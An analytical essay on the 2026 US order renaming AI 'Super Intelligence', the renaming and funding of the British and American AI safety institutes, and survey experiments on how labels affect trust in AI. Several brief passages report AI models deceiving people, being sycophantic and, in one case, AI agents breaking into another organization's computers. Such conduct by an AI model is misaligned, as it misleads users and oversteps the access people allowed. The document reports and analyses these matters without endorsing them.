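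This definition doesn't require a system to be powerful. The toy spam filter that looks for only two words meets it, because a person sets the objective, the filter builds its model by counting words in emails the user has already sorted, and its prediction moves a message to the junk folder. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees probably doesn't qualify, because it builds no model. A small classifier that scores job applicants qualifies, although the other disputed terms exclude it.

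Trump had used the same definition before. His January 2025 order calling for an AI action plan gives "artificial intelligence" the meaning in section 9401(3) (Federal Register, 2025). He therefore used two names for the same legal category within two years.

### The definition due in November

The borrowed definition may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence and to consider whether Congress should change the existing definition of AI. Neither the White House nor the press appears to have published a proposal by early December, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition on December 6. A draft may exist, since Kratsios had to send the proposal to the president, not to the public.

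Wiley expects the proposal to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on September 23. In it he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery, opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation, and described American work on model testing and cybersecurity. These aims don't determine which systems a definition should cover.

If Congress only changed the name in existing laws, their scope would stay the same, but a narrower definition could reduce it. Wiley thinks the proposal could affect laws that authorize AI standards work at NIST and research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress limited "Super Intelligence" to systems that outperform human experts and substituted the term throughout those laws, NIST might no longer have clear authority to write standards for programs that score job applicants.

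Revising the 2021 definition would be sensible whatever name is used, because it lists predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content, which the EU's AI Act includes. A chatbot still qualifies because it predicts tokens, but lawyers would not have to argue this if the definition mentioned text and images.

### The administration's reasons

Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The word can mean imitation, as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. The White House makes a similar complaint in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. As Stanciuc summarizes it, the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

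In the passage that Giella quotes, the order also argues that the technologies go far beyond what people had in mind when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. It says they amplify human ingenuity in science, medicine and other fields, and that the new name better fits their promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities".

The argument for the new name has some merit. The term "artificial intelligence" had no special authority, since John McCarthy chose it partly to raise money for a workshop. The best models of 2026 do advanced mathematics and long programming jobs, which "imitation" describes poorly. The order also has limited legal effect, since it leaves existing documents unchanged and places no duty on companies or the public.

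The historical claim is weaker, because McCarthy and his co-authors were ambitious. They wrote in their 1955 proposal that they wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They badly underestimated how long it would take.

A bigger difficulty is that the order justifies the name by what "today's frontier systems" can do, but applies it to every system in section 9401(3). The argument might support a new name for the most capable models, although the administration would then have needed a threshold, and thresholds bring their own problems. It does not justify using the name for a spam filter. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

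### The research meaning

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the order. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the current name with the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

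The usual definition of superintelligence requires breadth as well as strength. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but no one calls a chess program a superintelligence. Roll Call places superintelligence above artificial general intelligence, which would only equal human reasoning, and describes both as theoretical, whereas under the order's definition superintelligence has existed for decades. Some people in the industry expect superintelligence in the usual sense soon. Giella quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

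Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes Trump's move as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order uses the spelling "Super Intelligence", while researchers usually write "superintelligence". The two sound the same in speech, and reporters often ignore the difference in print. Roll Call used the researchers' spelling when it quoted Trump's UN speech. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, switches between the two spellings, and Giella does too.

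The name also affects how people read the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Technology executives signed it on the same day as the order, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Under the order's definition, "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general, but someone who works at one of the executives' companies might reasonably expect an agreement about machines that surpass people.

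### The bill to ban superintelligence

On September 23, the day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which Roll Call describes as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems.

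What the bill would ban is close to what researchers mean by "superintelligence", but broader. The ban would cover a program that could design a pathogen capable of killing everyone, even if it could do nothing else and so wasn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The precursor characteristics might extend the ban much further. Researchers have already found signs of deception in existing models, and an agent that edits its own code arguably modifies its own functions. Unless the full text narrows these descriptions, the ban could apply to some products already on sale, which few people would guess from the word "superintelligence".

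Someone who knew the term only from federal documents would make the opposite mistake and think that the bill banned nearly all AI. If "Super Intelligence" means everything that section 9401(3) covers, a ban on it would forbid spam filters, banks' credit-scoring models, machine-learning weather forecasts and much of the research that the Department of Energy announces under the new name.

| System | Super Intelligence under the order? | Superintelligence in research? | Banned by the bill, as Roll Call describes it? |
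|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| Program that scores job applicants | Yes | No | No |
| Leading chatbot model | Yes | Not by the usual definition | Perhaps, if it can deceive people or help design a weapon |
| Narrow program that could design a pathogen to kill everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine far better than people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A court would be very unlikely to read the ban in the order's sense, because courts apply the definition in the statute itself and the order binds only the executive branch. The confusion would come earlier, during debate over the bill. An agency summarizing the bill in the required vocabulary would have to write that it pauses advanced SI and bans superintelligence, and then explain that SI isn't short for superintelligence.

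On November 6, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", according to Inside the Suits. This is ordinary support for the AI industry if the term is read as the order uses it, but an endorsement of the machines the bill would outlaw if it is read as Sanders uses it. The ambiguity also makes polls hard to interpret. If 60% of respondents say the government should ban superintelligence, some may be thinking of a machine that could take over the world, and others of the chatbot on their phone.

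Sanders and Casar had announced their plan earlier in September, so Trump may have known about it when he picked the name. But the reason he gave was that "artificial" sounds fake, and the timing alone doesn't show that he had another reason.

### California, Congress and the agencies

California Governor Newsom responded within a day with Executive Order N-10-26, signed on September 30, which directs state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The two orders don't legally conflict, because they bind different agencies and Trump's never applied to the states, though Giella writes that Newsom's directly contradicts Trump's. Newsom's order was partly a political gesture, but it also keeps state agencies' vocabulary in line with California's statutes, including its law on frontier models.

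Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on December 1 that he could guarantee that from 2027 "Congress will not call artificial intelligence by the term SI". Giella reports that Lieu made an exception for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it, which would keep the term close to its research meaning. One member can't guarantee what Congress will do, but the order gives the president no power over the wording of bills, and lawmakers could ignore any definition that Kratsios proposes.

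The White House took weeks to adopt the new term. Inside the Suits checked several government pages on October 2, the day the order appeared in the *Federal Register*, and found that the White House home page still had the slogan "Lead the World in AI" and that AI.gov used "AI" 45 times but never "Super Intelligence". On October 8 Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, pointed out that this included his own White House. By October 29 the slogan read "Lead the World in SI", and AI.gov had a new title and no longer used "AI", though the White House menu still had one link labeled "AI.Gov".

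Giella reported that officials were mostly complying by early December, but found several large agencies using both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down.

Some of this mixing has causes other than disobedience or confusion. Inside the Suits notes that the order sets no date by which agencies must switch, so keeping "AI" on a page doesn't violate it. Older documents are exempt, and researchers who put "AI" in the name of a project chose it before the order or for an audience outside the government. Trump seems to want to go further. On October 27 he wrote that the administration would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term in all relevant documents, but he didn't name a new order to do this.

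### Two vocabularies for the same software

The immediate effect on companies is some extra clerical work. Dickey expects organizations to see "SI" in federal material while statutes, state laws, contracts, vendor questionnaires and their own policies keep using "AI". Wiley also expects international standards to keep using "AI", and expects the new term to appear in federal solicitations and guidance.

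Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks résumés to a federal agency, the state of California and private employers. Its current federal contract keeps the term "AI", but the agency's next solicitation may ask the company to list its "SI systems", while California and the private employers still ask about AI. Although the software is the same, the company can't treat the two terms as synonyms in its records. "SI" has the meaning in section 9401(3), and a state law or private contract may define "AI" more broadly or narrowly, so a simple statistical formula might count under one definition and not another. The company has to record which definition applies to each document. A careful compliance department was probably doing this already, since laws defined AI differently before the order.

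Searching is likely to be a bigger nuisance. A lawyer who searches for "artificial intelligence" may now miss some new federal guidance. "SI" is a poor search term because it is also the standard abbreviation for the International System of Units. NIST publishes the American guide to those units and has now used "SI" in the title of its draft framework for managing AI risk.

The White House has also made some older documents harder to find by changing their names in its fact sheet, which the order didn't require. Inside the Suits notes that the fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the government adopted the name, and to the previous administration's "SI policies". But the fact sheet keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". A historian or judge who relied on the fact sheet could search for the March document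 under the wrong name.

### What the public might take it to mean

Most voters on Truth Social preferred "super" to "superior", but the vote is poor evidence about public opinion and no evidence about understanding. The voters were Trump followers who chose to take part, and they could pick only between two new names, with no option to keep "artificial intelligence".

Some prominent people outside the government have adopted the new term, though the order doesn't require them to. Michael Dell, the head of Dell Technologies, used it in a product announcement the day after Trump signed the order, and Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" on X two days later. Both run companies with an interest in the administration's goodwill and in making their products sound impressive. Others have kept the old name. In a CBS interview that aired on November 8, Trump said "SI" and the interviewer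 said "AI" throughout.

The linguist Tony Thorne asks whether labels for technology should depend on consensus or decree. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026), he published chatbots' answers about which name they preferred. ChatGPT's answer has no authority, but it includes a good objection, that the new term can make a prediction about the future "sound like a description of an existing reality". People who believe that the government's software already surpasses human thinking may be less inclined to question it. An applicant who learns that "Super Intelligence" rejected a claim for benefits might not appeal, even if the software was a small classifier with a high error rate.

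The name could instead make people more wary. For years the word "superintelligence" has appeared mostly in warnings, and someone who has read them may be alarmed to find it on a bank regulator's website. Trump himself has alluded to such fears. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on December 4, according to Giella, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that." A third possibility is that people will get used to the term and hear it as another word for AI. Warnings about superintelligence in the research sense may then lose force, because the word will no longer suggest anything unusual.

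All three effects are plausible, and people may react differently. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same notice from a benefits agency, with "AI" in one version and "Super Intelligence" in the other. They could then ask people in each group how often they think the software makes mistakes, whether an official should check its decisions, and what a law banning superintelligence would forbid.

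## Names, institutes and research money

The order to write "Super Intelligence" didn't change any budgets. The name of an institute or grant program could matter more, because researchers use it to decide whether to apply and officials use it to decide what to fund. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and changed the institutes' priorities. It is harder to tell whether anyone would have received different funding under the old names.

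### Britain: from safety to security

The AI Safety Institute grew out of the taskforce for which the British government had announced £100 million in April 2023. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the taskforce's safety research moved to the institute, while the search for public-sector uses of AI stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The £100 million was for both kinds of work, so it isn't a fair baseline for the institute's budget.

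The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body the broad mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Bias was part of this mission from the beginning. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised tools for checking training data for bias. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote an early government description of the institute's work that included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed societal impacts as one of the institute's four areas, alongside misuse, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control.

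On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Yet in the same announcement Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

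These statements are consistent if bias was a bigger part of the institute's remit than of its work, and its publications mostly suggest that it was. Hogarth was exaggerating only slightly. The institute's early findings in February 2024 did include biased output, but its report that May on five language models covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards. That autumn, it and the American institute jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in similar areas.

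The AI Security Institute kept working on AI's effects on society after it was renamed. It lists "societal resilience" and "human influence" among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. In April 2026 it published research on making language models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It was still hiring for a Societal Impacts team in June 2026, according to its job advertisement *Research Engineer*. It also hadn't entirely dropped the word "safety". In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to strengthen "frontier AI safety".

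The institute dropped bias, which the government didn't regard as a security matter, and gave more attention to harms that it did. Some of these were everyday harms in the sense used here, so the change wasn't simply a move from everyday harms to catastrophic ones. The criminal misuse team studies how people use AI to make child sexual abuse images, and fraud is another of the crimes the government named.

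Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing bias and discrimination. The government had launched the challenge in 2023 with up to £400,000. The institute's budget for 2025–26 was £66 million, 165 times that maximum. The comparison leaves out the assurance work and regulators who deal with discrimination, but it suggests that work on bias didn't move to a program of similar size.

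### What happened to the British budget

The institute's budget fell slightly after "security" became part of its name in February 2025, which suggests that the word did not bring in money. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year for the institute from 2026–27 to 2029–30, 9% less than in 2025–26, to "maintain current operations". The settlement seems to continue an earlier plan. In November 2023 the government said that it meant to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

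Grants also changed little. The first fund under the new name offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for research on "AI security and safety", according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. In 2024 the institute had offered grants of the same maximum size for "systemic AI safety". Hogarth said the new fund would support work on misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems, and "strengthening our society against emerging threats". A researcher studying AI-made election propaganda could plausibly have applied to either fund, while one studying biased mortgage decisions would probably have had a better chance with the earlier one. However, the government's explicit statement about bias would have deterred the latter even if the institute had kept its old name.

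The large increase came 20 months after the renaming. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28, the annual budget will rise by two thirds, to £100 million. Much else had changed by then. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government had disbanded DSIT, which led members of the House of Lords to ask whether the institute could keep its momentum. OpenAI's agents had broken into another organization's computers, which gave any government a reason to pay for more testing. The word "security" may have made the request easier to defend in a budget, but the minister for AI still spoke of leading the world in "AI safety and security".

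Critics saw the renaming as a political signal. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute among those alarmed that bias had been dropped from the remit. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn toward military and national security uses of AI. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's comments about unleashing AI closely matched the Trump administration's complaint that governments were too averse to risk. If these readings are right, ministers wanted different priorities and chose the new name to announce them. The critics objected mainly to the sentence about bias, which the government could have written without changing the name.

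### The United States: from safety to standards

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In its vision statement that year, quoted in *What Is AI Safety?*, the institute described its purpose as advancing the "understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security.

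Lutnick's department nevertheless told the center to concentrate on national security. It was to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluate demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The old institute had done all of this. The clearest additions were tests of foreign models and a duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing their security and performance with those of American models and measuring how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

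The center dropped "safety" from its name and the British institute replaced it with "security", but both kept similar work on weapons, and their testing still overlapped heavily. This suggests that officials' views of which risks mattered influenced the work more than the names did.

Changes in wording may have mattered more for outside researchers. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent new instructions to the companies, universities and other organizations in its AI safety consortium. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted partners to contribute, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". An earlier version had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. The new version also left out tools for tracing where content came from and labeling synthetic media.

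The new instructions changed what research NIST asked for, as well as the vocabulary. Suppose a university team in the consortium had planned to measure whether a chatbot gives worse financial advice to older people. Under the earlier instructions, NIST had asked for this kind of work. Under the new ones, the team could still do it, but would have had more trouble presenting it as something NIST wanted. But the agreements organized cooperation and weren't grants, so the deletions alone don't show that anyone lost funding.

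### Searching grants for words

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, offers stronger evidence that a word can affect funding. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that NSF staff were searching existing grants for terms associated with diversity programs, including "bias", "women" and "trauma", and then looking more closely at the grants that contained them. The search was meant to carry out President Trump's orders against such programs.

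This method is unusually likely to misclassify AI research because "bias" has several technical meanings. Every standard neural network contains numbers called biases, which shift the output of its calculating units and have nothing to do with prejudice. Statisticians also call an estimate biased if it is too high or too low on average. A search for the word can't separate papers on discrimination from papers that use it in either technical sense, so only the later review by a person could correct the mistake. ProPublica found errors of this kind in a separate list of about 3,400 NSF grants compiled by Senator Ted Cruz's staff. One of the grants was for a study of mint plants, and its summary used the words "diversify" and "female".

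In April 2025 NSF announced that it would end grants that no longer matched its priorities, including ones on diversity and on misinformation. It ended well over 1,000 that spring. That total covers every field NSF funds, including education, so it doesn't measure how much research on AI harms stopped. It also doesn't separate grants ended for their subject from any ended for their wording.

Rewording is even harder to count. A researcher who once proposed to "reduce racial bias in a diagnostic model" might now propose to "improve accuracy across patient groups". The experiments could be identical, so if NSF funded the second proposal, research on bias would appear to decline even though its funding continued. A fair measurement would compare the methods in proposals from before and after 2025, including rejected ones, but NSF doesn't publish rejected proposals.

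Word choice affected the initial keyword search, since the same project could pass or fail depending on how its author described it. It probably had less effect on the final decision, because a reviewer could let through a flagged study of mint and could reject a project on discrimination that used none of the listed words.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the opposite case, in which unchanged work got a new label. The program, which applies AI to scientific research, began under a presidential order in November 2025, ten months before the administration adopted the term "Super Intelligence". When the department announced awards in 2026, it described them as Super Intelligence science, though many of the projects kept "AI" in their names. Anyone who counted federal grants by searching for "Super Intelligence" would see a new field appear in late 2026, although the program and its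 subject already existed.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

Both governments dropped the word "safety" while researchers were arguing about what it covered. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They compare this view with two narrower ones. One limits the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

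They test each conception by whether it explains what the recognized research in the field has in common, and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and isn't tied to any one kind of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, and a method that removes one may remove the other. Defining the field by catastrophe would divide research that belongs together, while defining it by engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether advanced AI would seek power, which is a long-standing part of the field.

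On the second standard, they imagine three research communities, each organized around one of the conceptions. The broad community funds whatever is expected to reduce harm most. The other two automatically pass over some useful projects because the harm isn't catastrophic or the method isn't engineering. They also worry about gatekeeping, where two teams might run the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that says its results apply to dangerous future systems would count as doing safety research.

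Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the objection that the broad definition would take resources from preventing catastrophe. They argue that such work would only lose its automatic priority. The broad community would still fund it if it reduces expected harm the most, and if it doesn't, the narrow community was making a mistake by putting it first. They therefore want funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophic risk, and companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams.

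The explanatory argument is convincing, but the practical one assumes too much. Choosing projects by how much harm they prevent is almost by definition the best rule for preventing harm, but that harm is hard to estimate. Even under the broad definition, a funder who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will rank the same proposals differently from one who thinks it is a fantasy. Specialization can also be useful. A cancer charity doesn't deny that heart disease kills people, and a government may get better results from one institute for weapons risks and another for discrimination, provided that it funds both.

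Even the broadest of the three definitions of "AI safety" excludes some work on everyday harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that research on power and legitimacy is often not about reducing harm, and that proposals for accountability are mainly about justice for people AI has already harmed. A project to help rejected benefit claimants get an explanation might therefore not count as AI safety.

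Fearnley and Habli approach the dispute through *concept creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Haslam's examples include bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The term later expanded *horizontally* to new settings, such as workplaces and the internet, and *vertically* to milder acts, such as one-off incidents.

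Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from a common definition in safety science, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "AI safety" has spread horizontally, to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically, from death and severe psychological injury to milder harms to emotional well-being, such as dependence on a chatbot. On their account, neither people worried about bias nor people worried about extinction use "safety" in its original sense.

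That is a useful correction to both sides, but it depends on whether the baseline is AI safety or safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, existential risk was part of AI safety from the start, although it was new to safety engineering. It is also odd to treat extinction as a new kind of harm when safety engineers have always counted deaths. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes the loss of human control and of a worthwhile future. That answer works for some scenarios but not for the simplest one, in which everyone dies. They quote institutions and researchers as evidence, but a count of how usage changed over time would test the claim better.

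Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening of AI safety is good overall. It encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm, and it may improve *safety cases*, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, by making their writers specify which harms they mean. But it also causes disputes over what the field should cover. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety regulator that also had to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers employed. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety.

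A funder's total for "AI safety" depends on which of these definitions it uses, even when the grants stay the same. Suppose a foundation makes four grants of £200,000.

| Grant | Reduces any harm | Catastrophic risk | Safety engineering | Safety-science baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model helps people make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hazard analysis of a biased hiring tool | Yes | No | Yes | No |
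| Interviews with mildly distressed chatbot users | Yes | No | No | No |
| Philosophical study of whether AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total for "AI safety" | £800,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 | £200,000 |

The second and third definitions give the same total, but only the pathogen test counts under both. A report that "AI safety funding" has doubled could therefore mean that a funder spent more or that whoever counted changed the definition.

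### Counting the money

Britain's October 2026 funding package is a real example of the same problem. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at about £600 million. Four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) described more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". HM Treasury lists only £415 million under the heading "AI Security": £120 million for the institute, £165 million for protection against biological threats, and £130 million for two cyber defense programs. Other parts of the package support British chip design and AI companies, so the larger totals presumably include industrial policy spending.

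The closest thing to a separate budget line for everyday harms is £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which would total £30 million over three years. The ratio between the two kinds of spending depends on how one classifies the rest.

| How to classify the package | Catastrophic risk | Everyday harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the institute as catastrophic-risk work | £120 million | £30 million | 4 to 1 |
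| Count everything under "AI Security" | £415 million | £30 million | About 14 to 1 |
| Move cyber defense to everyday harms | £285 million | £160 million | Less than 2 to 1 |

None of the rows is quite right, though the third is reasonable because criminals already attack hospitals and businesses. The institute studies fraud as well as weapons, and £65 million of the biological funding is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures that would also be useful in a natural epidemic. The package also omits what regulators and universities already spend on work about discrimination. Still, the table shows that someone could describe the same budget as heavily or only mildly tilted toward catastrophic risks without getting a figure wrong.

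General AI research receives more money than either category. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. The AI Security Institute's original budget for the same period was £240 million, 15% as much. UKRI's total includes funding for explainable AI and for systems that keep a person involved in decisions, which could reduce everyday harms. It also includes funding for work with no safety purpose, so the whole sum should not be counted as spending on everyday harms.

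In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run programs on both AI fairness and AI safety. In 2019 it joined Amazon in offering $20 million for "Fairness in AI", and in 2023 it joined the foundation Open Philanthropy in offering $20 million for "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems". Total NSF support for the two subjects may differ, since researchers can also study either one with ordinary NSF grants. In these two programs, however, the label did direct money, because applicants had to fit their proposals to the subject in the title. A private partner's interests also helped determine the subject of each program.

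Philanthropic figures are harder to compare. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research over several months. It is a leading funder of work on catastrophic risk, but many of the projects it invited used current models and could also help reduce other harms. That October, ten foundations including MacArthur and Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program whose subjects include democracy, education, work and culture.

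These two announcements are only weak evidence that everyday harms get more money than catastrophic risk, because the first is a single call from one funder and the second is a five-year pledge by ten. Humanity AI also supports beneficial uses of AI, which even the broad definition of AI safety excludes, and security is among its subjects. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could well be larger than both. A better comparison would classify individual grants by the harm they address, allow one grant to count toward several harms, and use the same years for every funder.

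## Experiments on labels and risk headlines

Survey researchers can test how a name affects opinions of an AI system by describing the same system to randomly assigned groups under different names and comparing their answers. A name's effect on government budgets can't be tested this way, because no government runs the same program twice under two names. The survey experiments show that a name can change how much people trust a system, at least in some settings. But they haven't tested most of the names that policymakers argue about, and people's opinions seem to depend more on the content of what they read about AI than on its vocabulary.

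### One system, ten names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on the names for software that makes or supports decisions. The first had 397 participants, mostly British, from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each participant saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "automated system", "artificial intelligence" or "robot", with no description of the software. They rated the software from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to picture and how complex, controllable, familiar, human-like and capable it seemed.

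The term used explained 44% of the variation in familiarity, 36% of the variation in how easily people could picture what it described, and between 11% and 18% of the variation in each of the other four properties. Some of this has little to do with wording, because a computer is a physical object and therefore easier to picture than an algorithm.

The comparison between "artificial intelligence" and "automated system" is more useful, because a company could call the same product by either name. Participants rated artificial intelligence as more complex (3.76 against 3.19), more human-like (2.39 against 1.82) and more capable (4.01 against 3.71). But they rated a "computer program" at least as capable as artificial intelligence, at 4.10.

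The name made no significant difference when participants judged whether the software would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks. No term's rating differed from that of "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Ratings differed by up to 1.8 points between tasks, with weather forecasting highest and diagnosing mental illness lowest. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

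### Who should judge Chris?

The second experiment gave 622 people a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, Chris works in a factory, and a manager or one of six kinds of software assigns him a machine part to check. In the other, he works in a call center, and the manager or software evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair this was to Chris and how much they trusted the result.

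| Who or what decides | Evaluation: fairness | Evaluation: trust | Assignment: fairness | Assignment: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
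| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When software evaluated Chris, people trusted it least under the label "artificial intelligence" and most under "sophisticated statistical model". The gap of 1.19 points is about one standard deviation, which is large for a change of name. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 40 to 48 people. After adjustment for participants' interest in technology, the plausible range is about 0.6 to 1.7 points for this gap, and almost zero to about 1.1 points for the gap between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence".

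When software assigned Chris a task, the order nearly reversed, and the statistical model came last on both measures. Langer and colleagues say some terms produce more trust "overall", but their coefficients for those terms apply only to the evaluation story. The task also mattered more than the name. Participants rated artificial intelligence 2.6 points fairer for assigning work than for evaluating it, while the biggest fairness gap between two names was about 1 point. On a third measure, a seven-question scale of whether the procedure was just, the name had no significant effect.

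The stories came from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager when the task was to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot" but not with the other four terms, and conclude that the choice of term could determine whether a study confirms Lee's result. This is a little too strong, because one of those four terms was "algorithm", Lee's own word, so something other than the term must have differed. The 0.34-point gap in trust between "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" in the work-assignment story is also small enough to be chance.

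The experiments show that the effect of a name depends on the setting, so they don't establish that "AI" always sounds worse than "algorithm". People may rely less on the name when they know more about the software, for example that it was right in 95% of tests. Langer and colleagues speculate that the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have attracted less attention if they had been called guidelines for trustworthy computer programs. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure attention to policy or support for it.

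### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, varied the message about AI instead of the name for it. They tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim by critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from everyday harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments on Prolific with preregistered hypotheses. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

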